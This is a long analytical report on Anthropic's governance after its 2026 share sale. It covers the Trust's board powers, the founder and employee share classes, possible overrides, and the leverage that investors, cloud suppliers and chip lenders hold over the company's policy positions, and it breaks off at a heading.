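They would also have needed 75 per cent of the board. On a full board of five with three Trust-elected directors, that meant four votes, at least two of them from Trust-elected directors. But the Trust was slow to fill its seats. While Kreps was the only director it had elected on a board of four, the other three made up 75 per cent and could have approved a change without him, if the rule counted sitting directors rather than seats.

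*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* counted the absence of anything worse in the charter as a small point in the company's favour. It also noted a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while the Trust kept its stock, which was hard to reconcile with the amendment rule. In 2026, loops read the revised charter and found no provision for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Any override, loops concluded, must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement was also private, and loops speculated that it might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways.

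Another worry was who could enforce the Trust. Morley and colleagues had written that the company could, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. AI Lab Watch first suspected a loophole, but an independent person later told the blog that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. The clause makes sense for a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to their duties. But the only enforcers the lawyers named were the company and its shareholders, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. A shareholder could accuse the trustees of neglecting financial returns, while a member of the public who thought they had neglected safety would have no obvious way to sue.

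The criticism became more prominent as the share sale approached. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) covered a Harvard Law paper that made the same argument as the headline. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque and reported that its terms were still undisclosed. It also said the Trust could block important decisions. The documents public at that point support the narrower claim that the Trust had a right to advance notice of some decisions and could try to stop them through the directors it elected. Anthropic published override terms in its prospectus on 26 October.

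### What the trustees did about policy stances

Anthropic credits the Trust with a broad role. In an invitation to the public to send it hard questions about AI, Anthropic wrote that the Trust had provided "impartial oversight" of its progress on its mission since early in the company's history. The announcement of Bernanke's appointment called the Trust a check on how Anthropic "develops and deploys AI". According to Kahn, trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. Those decisions could easily include whether to endorse a safety bill.

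No public record shows that the trustees discussed, approved or opposed Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 or SB 53. They are known to have elected directors, chosen new trustees and received reports on how the company follows its own safety policy. They also wrote the commentary of about two pages that closes Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, which covers the company's goal of having AI safety backed by law. The trustees could comment publicly on policy work there, but writing the commentary does not show that they had a say in either position.

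The closest known link between the Trust and Anthropic's lobbying is Cuéllar's move from the Trust to the company. He joined the Trust on 21 January 2026 and became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, presented the post as a response to the company's policy challenges. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, described the appointment in the context of the company's blacklisting by the Pentagon and its fights over export controls.

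Cuéllar may have brought the Trust's outlook into the office that handles such disputes. His move from the Trust to the company also weakens the Trust's claim to independence. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, but a trustee who might later want a senior job there has an incentive to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this incentive affected anything Cuéllar did in his six months as a trustee.

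Stubbs's case is milder. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he had helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to Claude and other models. He had dealt with Anthropic on behalf of a customer, and he stayed on the faculty's AI committee after joining the Trust.

The public silence about the trustees' role in policy is weak evidence that they had none, because the Trust does not have to make public filings and trustees who give private advice have little reason to announce it. Suppose a conversation in which the trustees talked managers out of weakening a position would have a one in ten chance of becoming public. Silence would then be 90 per cent likely if the conversation took place and certain if it did not.

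An open conflict, such as the trustees removing a director over a bill or a trustee resigning in protest, would probably have become public. The departures with known explanations were due to new jobs or conflicts of interest. So it is fairly safe to conclude that the trustees did not force a policy stance on unwilling managers by removing directors before October 2026. They may have influenced a stance through advice, or directors may have kept to a position because they expected the trustees to ask about it. Dated requests from the trustees for information about a particular bill would be good evidence of either, but Anthropic has not published any.

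## Who holds the votes since the November 2026 share sale

Anthropic's share sale left the Trust's power to choose most directors in place and, by design, gave the founders a majority in nearly every other shareholder vote. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that extra votes would help insulate Dario Amodei and the other founders from outside shareholder pressure. The company's leaders had never had extra votes.

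Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently agreed, since the founders' company received its special share in November. Some may have trusted the founders, and others may have wanted a listing so they could sell their shares. Either way, their consent is poor evidence of how they would react to a policy stance that cost them money.

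### What the buyers paid for

Anthropic's public share sale, at $83 a share, totaled about $81 billion, or $93.5 billion after the underwriters used their option to buy more. A $26 billion private sale brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that about $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold stock, and that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

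Most of the voting rules are on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained how the founders' share can end. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found a condition on the employees' shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | How it can change or end |
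|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes | Does not convert into another class |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the directors who form the board's majority | None | No expiry date |
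| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None | The holder loses it by joining a rival |

Owning a large part of Anthropic brings little voting power. After the sale Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, those stakes would be worth roughly $220 billion and $200 billion. Both companies hold Class N stock, which has no vote on general matters, whereas each Class A share has one. The seven technology firms in the private sale also received Class N. If one of them sells to an unrelated buyer, the buyer gets votes, but the same 49.9 per cent of the vote is then divided among more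 shares.

Amazon and Google also have financing contracts with Anthropic, which give them leverage that their shares do not.

### A vote that investors cannot win

If a hedge fund proposed a resolution asking Anthropic to withdraw its support for a state AI safety bill, the founders could defeat it even if every Class A share voted yes. The founders' special share, held through Founder LLC, carries 501 of every 1,000 votes, and all the Class A shares together carry 499. The prospectus warns that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even a resolution that passed would normally be only advisory, because Delaware law leaves the management of a company to its board.

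The fund could not get around this by buying newly issued shares, because the founders' share carries a fixed percentage of the votes rather than a fixed number. With 10 billion Class A shares in existence, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 5 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 15.06 billion. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more stock to the public would therefore not reduce the founders' majority.

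Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

The fund would do no better if it tried to replace the directors instead. The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' share is enough to decide all three. The Trust fills the other four. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market could not elect a director without help from the founders or the trustees. Investors had slightly more power before the sale, when loops counted one seat that preferred stockholders filled by themselves. That seat appears to be one of the three that the general vote now fills.

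According to a diagram in Zinner's article, filling one of the Trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the approver refused and the seat stayed empty, the board could again have three directors from the Trust and three from elsewhere, as it did for months before the sale.

### Where the founders and the Trust need each other

A merger or a change to the charter normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. The four Trust-elected directors can block either one at the board if they vote together, and the founders can block it at the shareholder vote. A buyer that wanted to acquire Anthropic and reverse its policy positions would therefore have to win over the founders and at least one Trust-elected director, however much it offered the public shareholders.

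Managers, including several of the founders, decide ordinary policy stances without needing either vote. According to Popular AI, the prospectus formally denies the Trust any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that its members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust elected Narasimhan and probably Liddell. This committee may be the most natural place for the board to discuss a safety bill, although nothing public suggests that managers must bring such bills to it.

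The trustees' independence has a small weakness. Before they appoint a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and the chair of its board. Stock exchange rules would usually require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, so that power is what allows a founder to sit on the committee. The committee cannot veto a candidate, but Amodei can object before the appointment is final.

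### When the founders disagree or leave

Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one will be able to outvote Dario Amodei and the six other founders. That is true of general votes as long as most of the founders agree. With all seven in Founder LLC, any four can direct the whole 50.1 per cent.

If no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 per cent of Class A votes support the hedge fund's resolution, 60 per cent of the votes attached to the founders' share also go to it, and it passes by 600 to 400. Seven founders can fail to reach a majority on a yes-or-no question only if at least one abstains. Six founders could also split three to three.

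Public shareholders could therefore matter a great deal in a dispute among the founders, though the founders would keep some influence because their Class A shares count in the split. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that Rijo describes as irrevocable. Those votes make almost no difference while the founders agree, but they could affect a close result during a deadlock if the shares are Class A.

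The founders' share of the general vote ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. At least five founders would have to leave first, so their share could last for decades. Once it ends, Class A shareholders would hold the entire general vote. The hedge fund could then win its resolution and compete for the three seats that the founders had controlled.

Investors might need three annual elections to win those seats. After the founders' share ends, the board divides into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term, and the three seats could each be in a different group. Many companies once used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to resist hostile takeovers. Most large American companies have since switched to electing every director each year, according to KSL, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Even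 if investors won all three seats, the board would still have four directors chosen by the Trust.

Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. That prediction is reasonable but overstates the Trust's legal powers. The Trust would still fill four seats and have no right to manage the company. Its influence would grow because no other shareholder could count on winning a general vote, and because the trustees would no longer be dealing with the founders.

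Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share going away or passing to someone else. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. That purpose is so broad that this requirement does little to protect any particular policy stance.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

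The original failsafe let shareholders override the trustees, and Morley and colleagues said it would safeguard shareholders' interests. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would mean that the people best placed to do so now work at the company.

The prospectus cover and press reports are consistent with an override by founders and employees, but also with a much narrower power. According to the cover, the founders' 50.1 per cent does not apply to the election of the Trust's directors, so the founders cannot remove those directors by an ordinary vote. The Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for exceptions. Employees vote on "certain limited matters", which the cover does not name and Popular AI described as specified protections. A month before the filing, Business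 Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

The governing terms are in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the prospectus as Exhibit 99.1, alongside the founders' agreement. Mowshowitz's one-line summary omits the size of the employee majority required and does not distinguish reversing a single trustee decision from ending the Trust. His claim is therefore good reason to think an override exists, but not that it would be easy to use.

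The missing numbers affect how freely the trustees can act. If Anthropic's managers lobbied to weaken a bill on testing, the trustees might respond by replacing two directors. If the founders and half of the employees could reverse this within a week, the trustees would have to gauge staff opinion before doing anything controversial. If an override required 85 per cent of employees and a year's notice, the new directors could change the company's position on the bill long before anyone removed them. Both sets of terms are invented, but either would fit Mowshowitz's summary.

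Requiring the employees' agreement would at least stop the founders from abolishing the Trust by themselves. It would also formalise a power that employees already have. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft during the revolt that brought Sam Altman back (Fortune, 2026). They had no special class of stock, and Anthropic's employees could make the same threat whatever the trust agreement allows.

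But such an override would let people with a financial interest overrule people chosen for having none. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. Many employees also hold stock or expect to receive it, although the Class E shares that carry their special votes have no economic value. Employees may still care more about safety than the average investor, and some probably joined for that reason. However, an employee who leaves for a rival laboratory in protest loses the vote.

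### Protection from investors and accountability to the Trust

The voting structure insulates the founders from investors very well, but it does much less to ensure that they use their freedom for the company's mission.

Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan. The founders have worked on that mission since 2021, a commitment public shareholders have not made. But nobody outside Founder LLC can vote its members out, and Anthropic made a different argument for the Trust in 2023, when it wanted a structure that would give directors "the requisite accountability" to balance profit and public benefit.

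The founders might come to believe that a testing law they once supported would let a less careful competitor get ahead. Investors who agreed would not need to apply pressure. The trustees might disagree, and their four directors could outvote the other three. Founder control weakens this check if the founders can turn to the employees for an override, or if the trustees avoid the dispute because they expect to lose. The stance would then change even though the structure had worked as designed against investors.

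Experts and investors disagree about whether this much protection is wise. According to Lichtenberg, large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years but keep buying the shares. He cited data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

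Ritter's figures suggest that shareholders in technology companies have not usually earned lower returns under founder control. They do not show that founder control caused the higher returns, since founders with the most promising companies can demand the most favourable terms. The figures also cover very few companies with anything like Anthropic's Trust.

Fried, a critic of boards that guard a company's mission and answer to nobody, gave Fortune the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and said of the board members, "They couldn't easily be removed," no matter how much damage they did to Unilever. After Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories, several American states sold pension fund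 holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections.

Fried objected that owners could not remove directors who were costing them money. But the case also shows that a mission board can keep its seats and still lose a dispute over policy, because Unilever controlled the business and could sell part of it. No investor in Anthropic has comparable control, so the case is a better warning about the founders. They run the company and could undermine a position that the Trust's directors supported, even if all of those directors kept their seats.

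The investor research firm PitchBook (2026) treated the company's governance as a major uncertainty before the filing. It gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0, but expected that the score could fall as low as 5.5 or rise only to 8.5 once the prospectus showed whether the founders had control and whether the Trust kept its status. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the filing with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. That description seems fair, because no company of this size has yet tried to serve public shareholders, controlling founders and a trust at once.

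### Pressure that does not need votes

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sell their shares. If enough of them sell because they dislike a policy stance, the price falls, which reduces the wealth of the people who decide whether to keep the stance. Each founder has about 240 million shares, so a one-dollar fall in the price costs each of them about $240 million on paper. By comparison, Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million. Even if he gave away 80 per cent of his shares, the same fall would cost him about $48 million. People with billions of dollars may not care much about such losses, and the founders' pledges suggest that money is not their main concern.

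Employees are likely to care more about the share price. A company that pays partly in stock has to offer more of it when the price is low, or lose candidates to competitors. Whatever voting rights the shares carry, a manager might reasonably consider whether endorsing an unpopular bill would make it harder to hire engineers.

The price also determines how much Anthropic raises from the shares it sells. If a controversial stance had lowered the offer price by 5 per cent, the company would have received almost $6 billion less for the same shares, about as much as a law costing it $500 million a year would cost over twelve years. Axios thought a discount was more likely if Anthropic's public benefit status drew attention again, as it arguably did during the dispute with the Pentagon. There is no evidence that any single bill has moved the price by that much, but managers preparing for a share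 sale may not want to take the risk.

This pressure is probably weaker now than it was before the sale. Zinner reported that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments would fall due in the year after September 2026. The $117 billion from the sale would cover these by itself, and the company already had considerable cash. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, and if revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, it will need investors again. Kahn predicted in October that the flotation would put increasing pressure on the company's governance, and a large funding gap would be one source of that pressure.

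Anthropic's charter, prospectus and trust agreement can show who could win if investors, founders and trustees used all their votes in a dispute over a policy stance, but not whether they ever had such a dispute over an actual bill or who won it.

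## What Amazon, Google and the chip suppliers can withhold

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their Class N stock gives them no vote on general matters. They have more power as suppliers and lenders. They rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and have promised money that Anthropic can collect only if it meets certain conditions. A supplier that disliked Anthropic's position on a bill could threaten to withhold some of this. Anthropic's managers would have reason to worry if the company badly needed what the supplier provides and the supplier could do without Anthropic.

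### How the stakes grew

Amazon's first investment, in September 2023, was a $1.25 billion convertible note, a loan that later turns into stock. Patel (2023) reported in *Amazon Anthropic* that it came with an option to invest up to $4 billion in total. Patel thought the investment really cost Amazon much less, because Amazon was probably paying in credits for its own cloud services. Amazon promised another $4 billion in November 2024. Google had invested more than $3 billion by 2025, and in April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion more. Fortune (2026) reported that $10 billion of this was available immediately and the other $30 billion depended on milestones.

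Most of the figures below come from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in autumn 2023 | Up to $4 billion, September | Up to $2 billion, October |
| Paid in before the flotation | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Bought in the private sale of November 2026 | None | About $10 billion |
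| Shares held afterwards | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Part of Anthropic's stock | 14.6 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
| Value at the $83 offer price | $161 billion | $147 billion |

These values are lower than the same percentages of the $1.5 trillion headline valuation, which counts about 18.1 billion shares, including many that Anthropic has not issued yet. The percentages refer to the 13.2 billion shares that existed just after the sale, which were worth about $1.10 trillion, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

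Amazon profited most from its earliest money. Its notes from 2023 and 2024 convert into stock at set prices, about $2.09 a share for some and $5.05 for others, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, each dollar lent at the lower price was worth about $40.

### How a 12 per cent cap allows a 14.6 per cent stake

Amazon can convert its notes only while its stake in Anthropic is at or below 12 per cent. It could have waived this cap for the flotation but chose not to. It still ended up with 14.6 per cent, probably because the cap and the reported stake use different share counts.

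The figures that Cape Fear Advisors took from the prospectus support this explanation. Without converting any notes at the flotation, Amazon would have held about 1.64 billion shares, already 12.4 per cent of the 13.2 billion outstanding. A 12 per cent cap based on that count would have blocked every conversion, but Amazon converted notes into another 293 million shares. If those shares took it exactly to its limit, the cap must be based on about 16.1 billion shares, which would include some that Anthropic has not yet issued.

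Amazon's remaining notes could become about 1.55 billion more shares and bring its stake to 23.6 per cent. They convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic repays any left at maturity in cash. Amazon could hardly use repayment as a threat, because it lent only $6.2 billion through all of these notes, while the shares it has yet to receive were worth $128 billion at the offer price.

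Google has a cap of its own, at 14.99 per cent. Neither cap limits what the two companies can do as suppliers.

### What unlocks the remaining money

Anthropic filed its main financing contracts with the prospectus in October 2026. Rijo found that some of the money depends on how many chips arrive and some on how much revenue Anthropic earns. The amounts below are those remaining after the flotation.

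| Funder | Still available | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Milestones, which Google can link to Anthropic's revenue |
| AMD, a chip maker | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |
| Broadcom, a chip maker | Up to $42 billion, as loans | Rent falling due on chips that Anthropic leases |

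Amazon's offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That term usually covers an IPO. If it does here, Anthropic has until about May 2029 to meet the milestones.

The flotation reduced Google's and AMD's leverage. Before it, Google still had $20 billion of conditional funding to provide, and its $10 billion share purchase counted towards that sum. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase likewise met half of its commitment. As Zinner pointed out, Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to receive the money from these purchases.

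A revenue target could make a policy stance more expensive for Anthropic, even though it gives Google no say in the company's lobbying. Suppose Anthropic needs $100 billion in annual revenue to unlock Google's last $10 billion, and expects to earn $101 billion. A stance that drives away customers worth $2 billion a year would then also cost Anthropic the $10 billion. This could happen without Google objecting to the stance or even knowing about it. The real targets are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has ever been close enough to one for this to matter.

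Amazon and AMD are funders that also supply chips, so they may be able to delay their milestones by delivering the chips late. Doing this to object to a bill would be expensive, because it would also postpone their own sales.

### Broadcom's loans and the penalty for default

Anthropic has agreed to lease computing equipment from Broadcom for five years at a cost of about $125.2 billion. Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of that sum, toward the rent. Anthropic borrows by giving Broadcom a note instead of paying rent in cash, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter.

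Notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract carry 13 per cent. If Anthropic left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

Anthropic faces a much larger penalty if it defaults on the lease. Certain failures to pay or meet its other obligations could make a substantial part of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

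Other lenders now have an interest in this rent. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Its lenders will want Anthropic to stay solvent and keep paying. They have less reason than Google to care about a rule on advanced models, unless it threatens those payments.

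### Whether the contracts mention policy

The contract terms that Rijo, Zinner and Reuters describe concern revenue, chips, capacity and rent. None mentions Anthropic's position on a law, its lobbying or its political spending, so endorsing a bill would not by itself breach any of them.

Large parts of the contracts are redacted, including Google's revenue targets, the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's milestones, chip prices and several conversion prices. The redactions could in theory also hide a policy condition. But securities rules let a company redact contract terms only if they are both confidential and immaterial, which roughly means unimportant to a reasonable investor. A clause that let Google withhold $10 billion because of Anthropic's position on a bill would be hard to describe as immaterial.

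The contracts therefore probably do not contain an explicit policy condition. The suppliers would not need one to apply pressure, because Anthropic has to come back to them for more capacity. A supplier's executive could mention pending legislation while negotiating the next contract, and the signed version would not record it.

### Cash compared with commitments

Anthropic can now afford to lose a lot of conditional funding. The $131 billion it held before the flotation and the $117 billion it expected to keep from the sale total $248 billion, less whatever it spent in the meantime. That is three and a half times the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, before any revenue.

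Amazon, Google and AMD could still withhold $27.5 billion, or 11 per cent of that cash. The loss would matter to Anthropic, but the company could still pay the next year's bills.

The longer-term position is less comfortable, because the cash covers only 28 per cent of the roughly $900 billion in total commitments. Published totals vary with what they include. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion for leases of computing and infrastructure alone.

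If the roughly $829 billion due after the first year were spread evenly over nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Revenue would therefore have to keep growing to cover these contracts alone, without counting staff pay. If growth stalled, investors and lenders would regain much of the leverage they lost when Anthropic went public.

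Amazon, Google and the chip suppliers had more leverage in earlier years. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, those costs were 55 per cent of revenue. Anthropic could not have kept up the earlier spending for long without outside money, and it endorsed SB 53 only a few months after that first half of 2025. Its comfortable finances after the flotation are therefore a poor guide to how exposed it was when it took its main positions on California's bills.

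### Replacing a computing supplier

Anthropic can replace one investor's money with another's more easily than it can replace computing capacity. The table compares each of five Anthropic commitments with the supplier's revenue. The revenue shares come from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
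|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion | Five years | 39 per cent |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | 4.1 per cent |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | 1.5 per cent |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | To June 2033 | 2.1 per cent |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | 39 per cent |

Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. Anthropic said in the May 2026 funding announcement, published by its investor GIC (2026), that it had arranged up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, along with access to SpaceX's chips. Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. If one supplier refused to sign another contract, Anthropic could ask the others for more capacity.

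Anthropic could not switch suppliers quickly. Amazon remained its main cloud provider and its partner in training models. The deal with Amazon was the same size as the deal with Google and Broadcom, so replacing either would require finding as much capacity as the other provides. New capacity also takes time to arrive. Anthropic's loan agreement with Broadcom took effect in March 2026, but chip deliveries start only in 2027. Software written for one company's chips usually needs work before it runs well on another's.

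Anthropic leases tensor processing units from Broadcom, which develops them with Google. A serious dispute with Google might therefore put both relationships at risk. The two commitments total about $246 billion, more than a quarter of all Anthropic's commitments.

A supplier could cause Anthropic trouble without breaking a contract, by offering its next batch of capacity to someone else. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more capacity than it has already ordered. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers may favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A company short of chips might worry more about this than about losing a few billion dollars in funding.

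Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also affect Anthropic's sales. Their cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Over the first nine months, the share was about 44 per cent. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices. If Amazon's sales staff began steering customers towards Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic could lose revenue without being able to prove why. Many customers would probably follow Claude elsewhere, but moving would take time.

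### What the suppliers would lose

Amazon and Google would hurt themselves by damaging Anthropic. If Anthropic's share price fell 10 per cent from $83, Google would lose about $15 billion and Amazon about $29 billion, counting the shares Amazon's notes can still convert into. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic.

Amazon and Google would also lose a customer, though neither depends on what Anthropic pays for computing. Amazon could lose the 1.5 per cent of its revenue that comes from Anthropic without much difficulty. Broadcom is in a weaker position because it expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027. If Broadcom threatened to stop supplying Anthropic over its stance on a bill, Anthropic would have good reason not to believe the threat.

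These shareholdings make the suppliers' threats less credible but give them more reason to object to a costly stance. If investors expected a testing law to reduce Anthropic's value by 2 per cent, Amazon would stand to lose almost $6 billion, again counting its notes. Even without making a threat, it could ask Anthropic to seek an amendment, and managers who value the relationship might agree.

Google's interests are more mixed because it sells Gemini to many of the customers Anthropic wants. When Anthropic does well, Google gains as a shareholder but may lose as a competitor. Google might oppose Anthropic's position on a bill that covers every developer of advanced models mainly because of what the law would cost Google. Anthropic says in its prospectus that such conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

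### What competition regulators found

Regulators in Britain and the United States examined these partnerships when the investments were much smaller. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Anthropic's British turnover and the two companies' combined share of supply were too low. The decision did not depend on how much influence Amazon had. In November 2024 the authority concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic.

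That second finding is some evidence that Google was not directing Anthropic in 2024. However, material influence in British merger law concerns a company's commercial behaviour, and the authority was not investigating Anthropic's letters to legislators. By then, Google had also invested only a small part of the about $33 billion it has now invested.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, and some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive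 technical and business information.

The American report makes influence look more plausible than the British decision on Google does. But the report described three partnerships together, so some of the rights it listed may not have applied to Anthropic, and it did not find that Amazon or Google had used any of them to change a policy stance. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the commission's chair, was still concerned in November 2026, when she told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported.

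### Whether anyone used this leverage

A supplier's right to withhold money or chips does not show that the supplier used it to influence Anthropic's policy positions, and Zinner makes the same point about the rights in Anthropic's contracts. Showing such influence would require something like a message linking a payment to Anthropic's position on a bill, or a delivery delayed after a disagreement with no ordinary explanation. No such evidence has become public.

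In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. Two months later Google made its largest commitment to Anthropic, up to $40 billion, which suggests that this decision, at least, did not deter it. Google may have agreed with Anthropic, or disagreed and still expected to make money. Either way, Anthropic did not have to give up its position to get the funding.

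A supplier can also affect Anthropic's relations with government without withholding anything. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reported a possible case in June 2026, involving Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Raising concerns about a model is different from asking Anthropic to change its position on a law, and no public evidence links Jassy's concerns to Amazon's funding. But an investor with Amazon's access to officials could make a stance harder for Anthropic to maintain while still providing all the funding it had promised.

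## Money from Gulf and Singaporean state funds

State investment funds give Anthropic money but not chips or cloud services, so they have less leverage over it than Amazon and Google do. But Gulf governments want to build large data centres with American chips, and Anthropic has asked Washington to restrict where those chips go. If funders' wishes affect Anthropic's policy stances, its position on chip exports is a likely place to see it.

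### Saudi money and the FTX stake

FTX, whose head led Anthropic's second funding round, later went bankrupt and had to sell its holdings to repay creditors. These included a stake of about 8 per cent in Anthropic, for which it had paid $500 million. In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for the stake. According to The Block's summary, the report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic's executives had cited national security.

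Anthropic's objection did not keep out all Gulf investors. FTX agreed to sell most of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, and BTW Media reported that the largest buyer was a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). That company agreed to pay nearly $500 million. The money went to FTX's estate, so Anthropic gained an Emirati shareholder without raising any cash from the sale.

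### Amodei's memo of July 2025

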